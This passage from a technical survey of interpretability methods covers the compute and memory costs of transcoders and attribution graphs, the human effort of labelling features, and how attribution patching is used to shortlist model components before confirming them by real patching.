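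Memory becomes a problem for longer prompts. At the same rate of 235 active features per token, a 1,000-token prompt would have 235,000 active features, and a full table of the edges between them would have 55 billion entries. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes avoid computing the whole graph by starting at the answer and tracing back from the most influential features found so far first. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses a similar procedure and stops at 7,500 features, partly because larger graphs are hard to fit in memory. A 32-token prompt would reach this limit at the same rate.

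### Training a transcoder

Before drawing any graph of features, someone has to train a transcoder for the model. Ameisen and colleagues estimated what a cross-layer transcoder would cost for two of Google's open-weight models:

| Model | Features | Training tokens | Estimated H100-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2 million | 1 billion | 210 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5 million | 3 billion | 3,844 |

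These times are estimates that assume the hardware runs at half its peak speed. Llama 3.1 8B is close in size to the larger Gemma, so training a comparable transcoder for it would probably also take thousands of hours. Each transcoder only has to be trained once. Spread over 1,000 graphs, the larger transcoder's training time would come to about 3.8 hours per graph.

The final training run may not take the most GPU time. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) used about 140 hours on H200s, a newer GPU, to train five transcoders on all layers of Gemma 3 4B. Training runs and searches for good settings on a single layer of the same model took about 300 hours, and tracing circuits through the transcoders took another 65.

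Cross-layer transcoders are also large, because each feature needs a separate output vector for every layer it writes to. In a model with 32 layers, they have about eight times as many parameters as separate transcoders with the same number of features. Ameisen and colleagues nevertheless found that cross-layer transcoders did at least as well for the same amount of training compute, because they needed fewer features. But using one still takes a lot of memory. *Circuit-Diff* used a transcoder with only 426,000 features, and its main constraint was the GPU's 48 GB of memory. It had to load the transcoder into the computer's ordinary memory first, then copy part of it to the GPU in slices.

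Graphs of neurons need neither the training nor the extra memory, which is a strong reason to start with them when explaining only a few answers from a new model.

### Human work

Patching requires someone to write contrast prompts. For the indirect-object task, a template with interchangeable names can produce thousands of them. Open-ended questions have no such template, so each may need its own contrast prompt. Direct attribution, information flow routes and attribution graphs need no contrast prompts, so people can apply them to any text the model has processed.

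Attribution graphs instead require work after they are built. Even a pruned graph often contains hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, which Ameisen and colleagues consider too much to interpret at once. Someone has to label the features, group them and choose which paths to test. ADAG, a pipeline by Arora and colleagues, automates much of the labelling and grouping. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes another method that groups features automatically. A person still has to decide whether the resulting description is a good explanation.

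### Shortlisting and confirming

Estimates take little compute and patching is reliable for single components, so researchers often combine them. They score every component with a fast method, then patch only those with the highest scores. At the speed measured in *Circuit-Diff*, attribution patching followed by 1,000 real patches would take about four minutes instead of 25 days for the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B.

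The estimates don't have to be accurate for this to work, as long as the important components rank near the top. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites a Python documentation-completion task where EAP's scores explained only about 27% of the variation in patching effects, yet EAP still recovered known circuits better than ACDC did.

Patching the components on the shortlist shows which ones were included by mistake, but components wrongly left off are never tested. Nanda, like Kramár and colleagues, therefore considers omissions the more serious error.

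In the clean run of the four-part network, attribution patching gives A and B scores of 2, C a score of −1.5 and D a score of 0. If we can patch only two parts, we choose A and B and find that each has an effect of just 0.5. We never test C, although its effect of −1.5 is the largest in magnitude in the network. The estimate for C was exactly right, but the estimates for A and B were so high that C was left off the shortlist. When the shortlist is short, overestimating some parts can therefore cause us to miss others that matter more.

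A longer list would include C, but it wouldn't help with components that the fast method can't detect. Direct logit attribution would put the duplicate token heads in GPT-2 small at the bottom of the list, and a trace with frozen attention would underrate the S-inhibition heads.

*When Attribution Patching Lies* proposes an intermediate step that uses a diagnostic to flag unreliable estimates and applies the second-order correction only to those. If the diagnostic flags an underrated component, the correction could move it onto the list before patching begins.

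Kramár and colleagues patched random subsets of the components outside the top 1,024 to put an upper limit on the effects a shortlist has missed. If one of these components has a large effect, subsets that contain it should on average change the score by a different amount from subsets that don't. Testing more subsets usually lowers the limit, but each one requires another forward pass. The calculation also assumes that the effects of the patched components roughly add up, which may not hold when there are backups like C.
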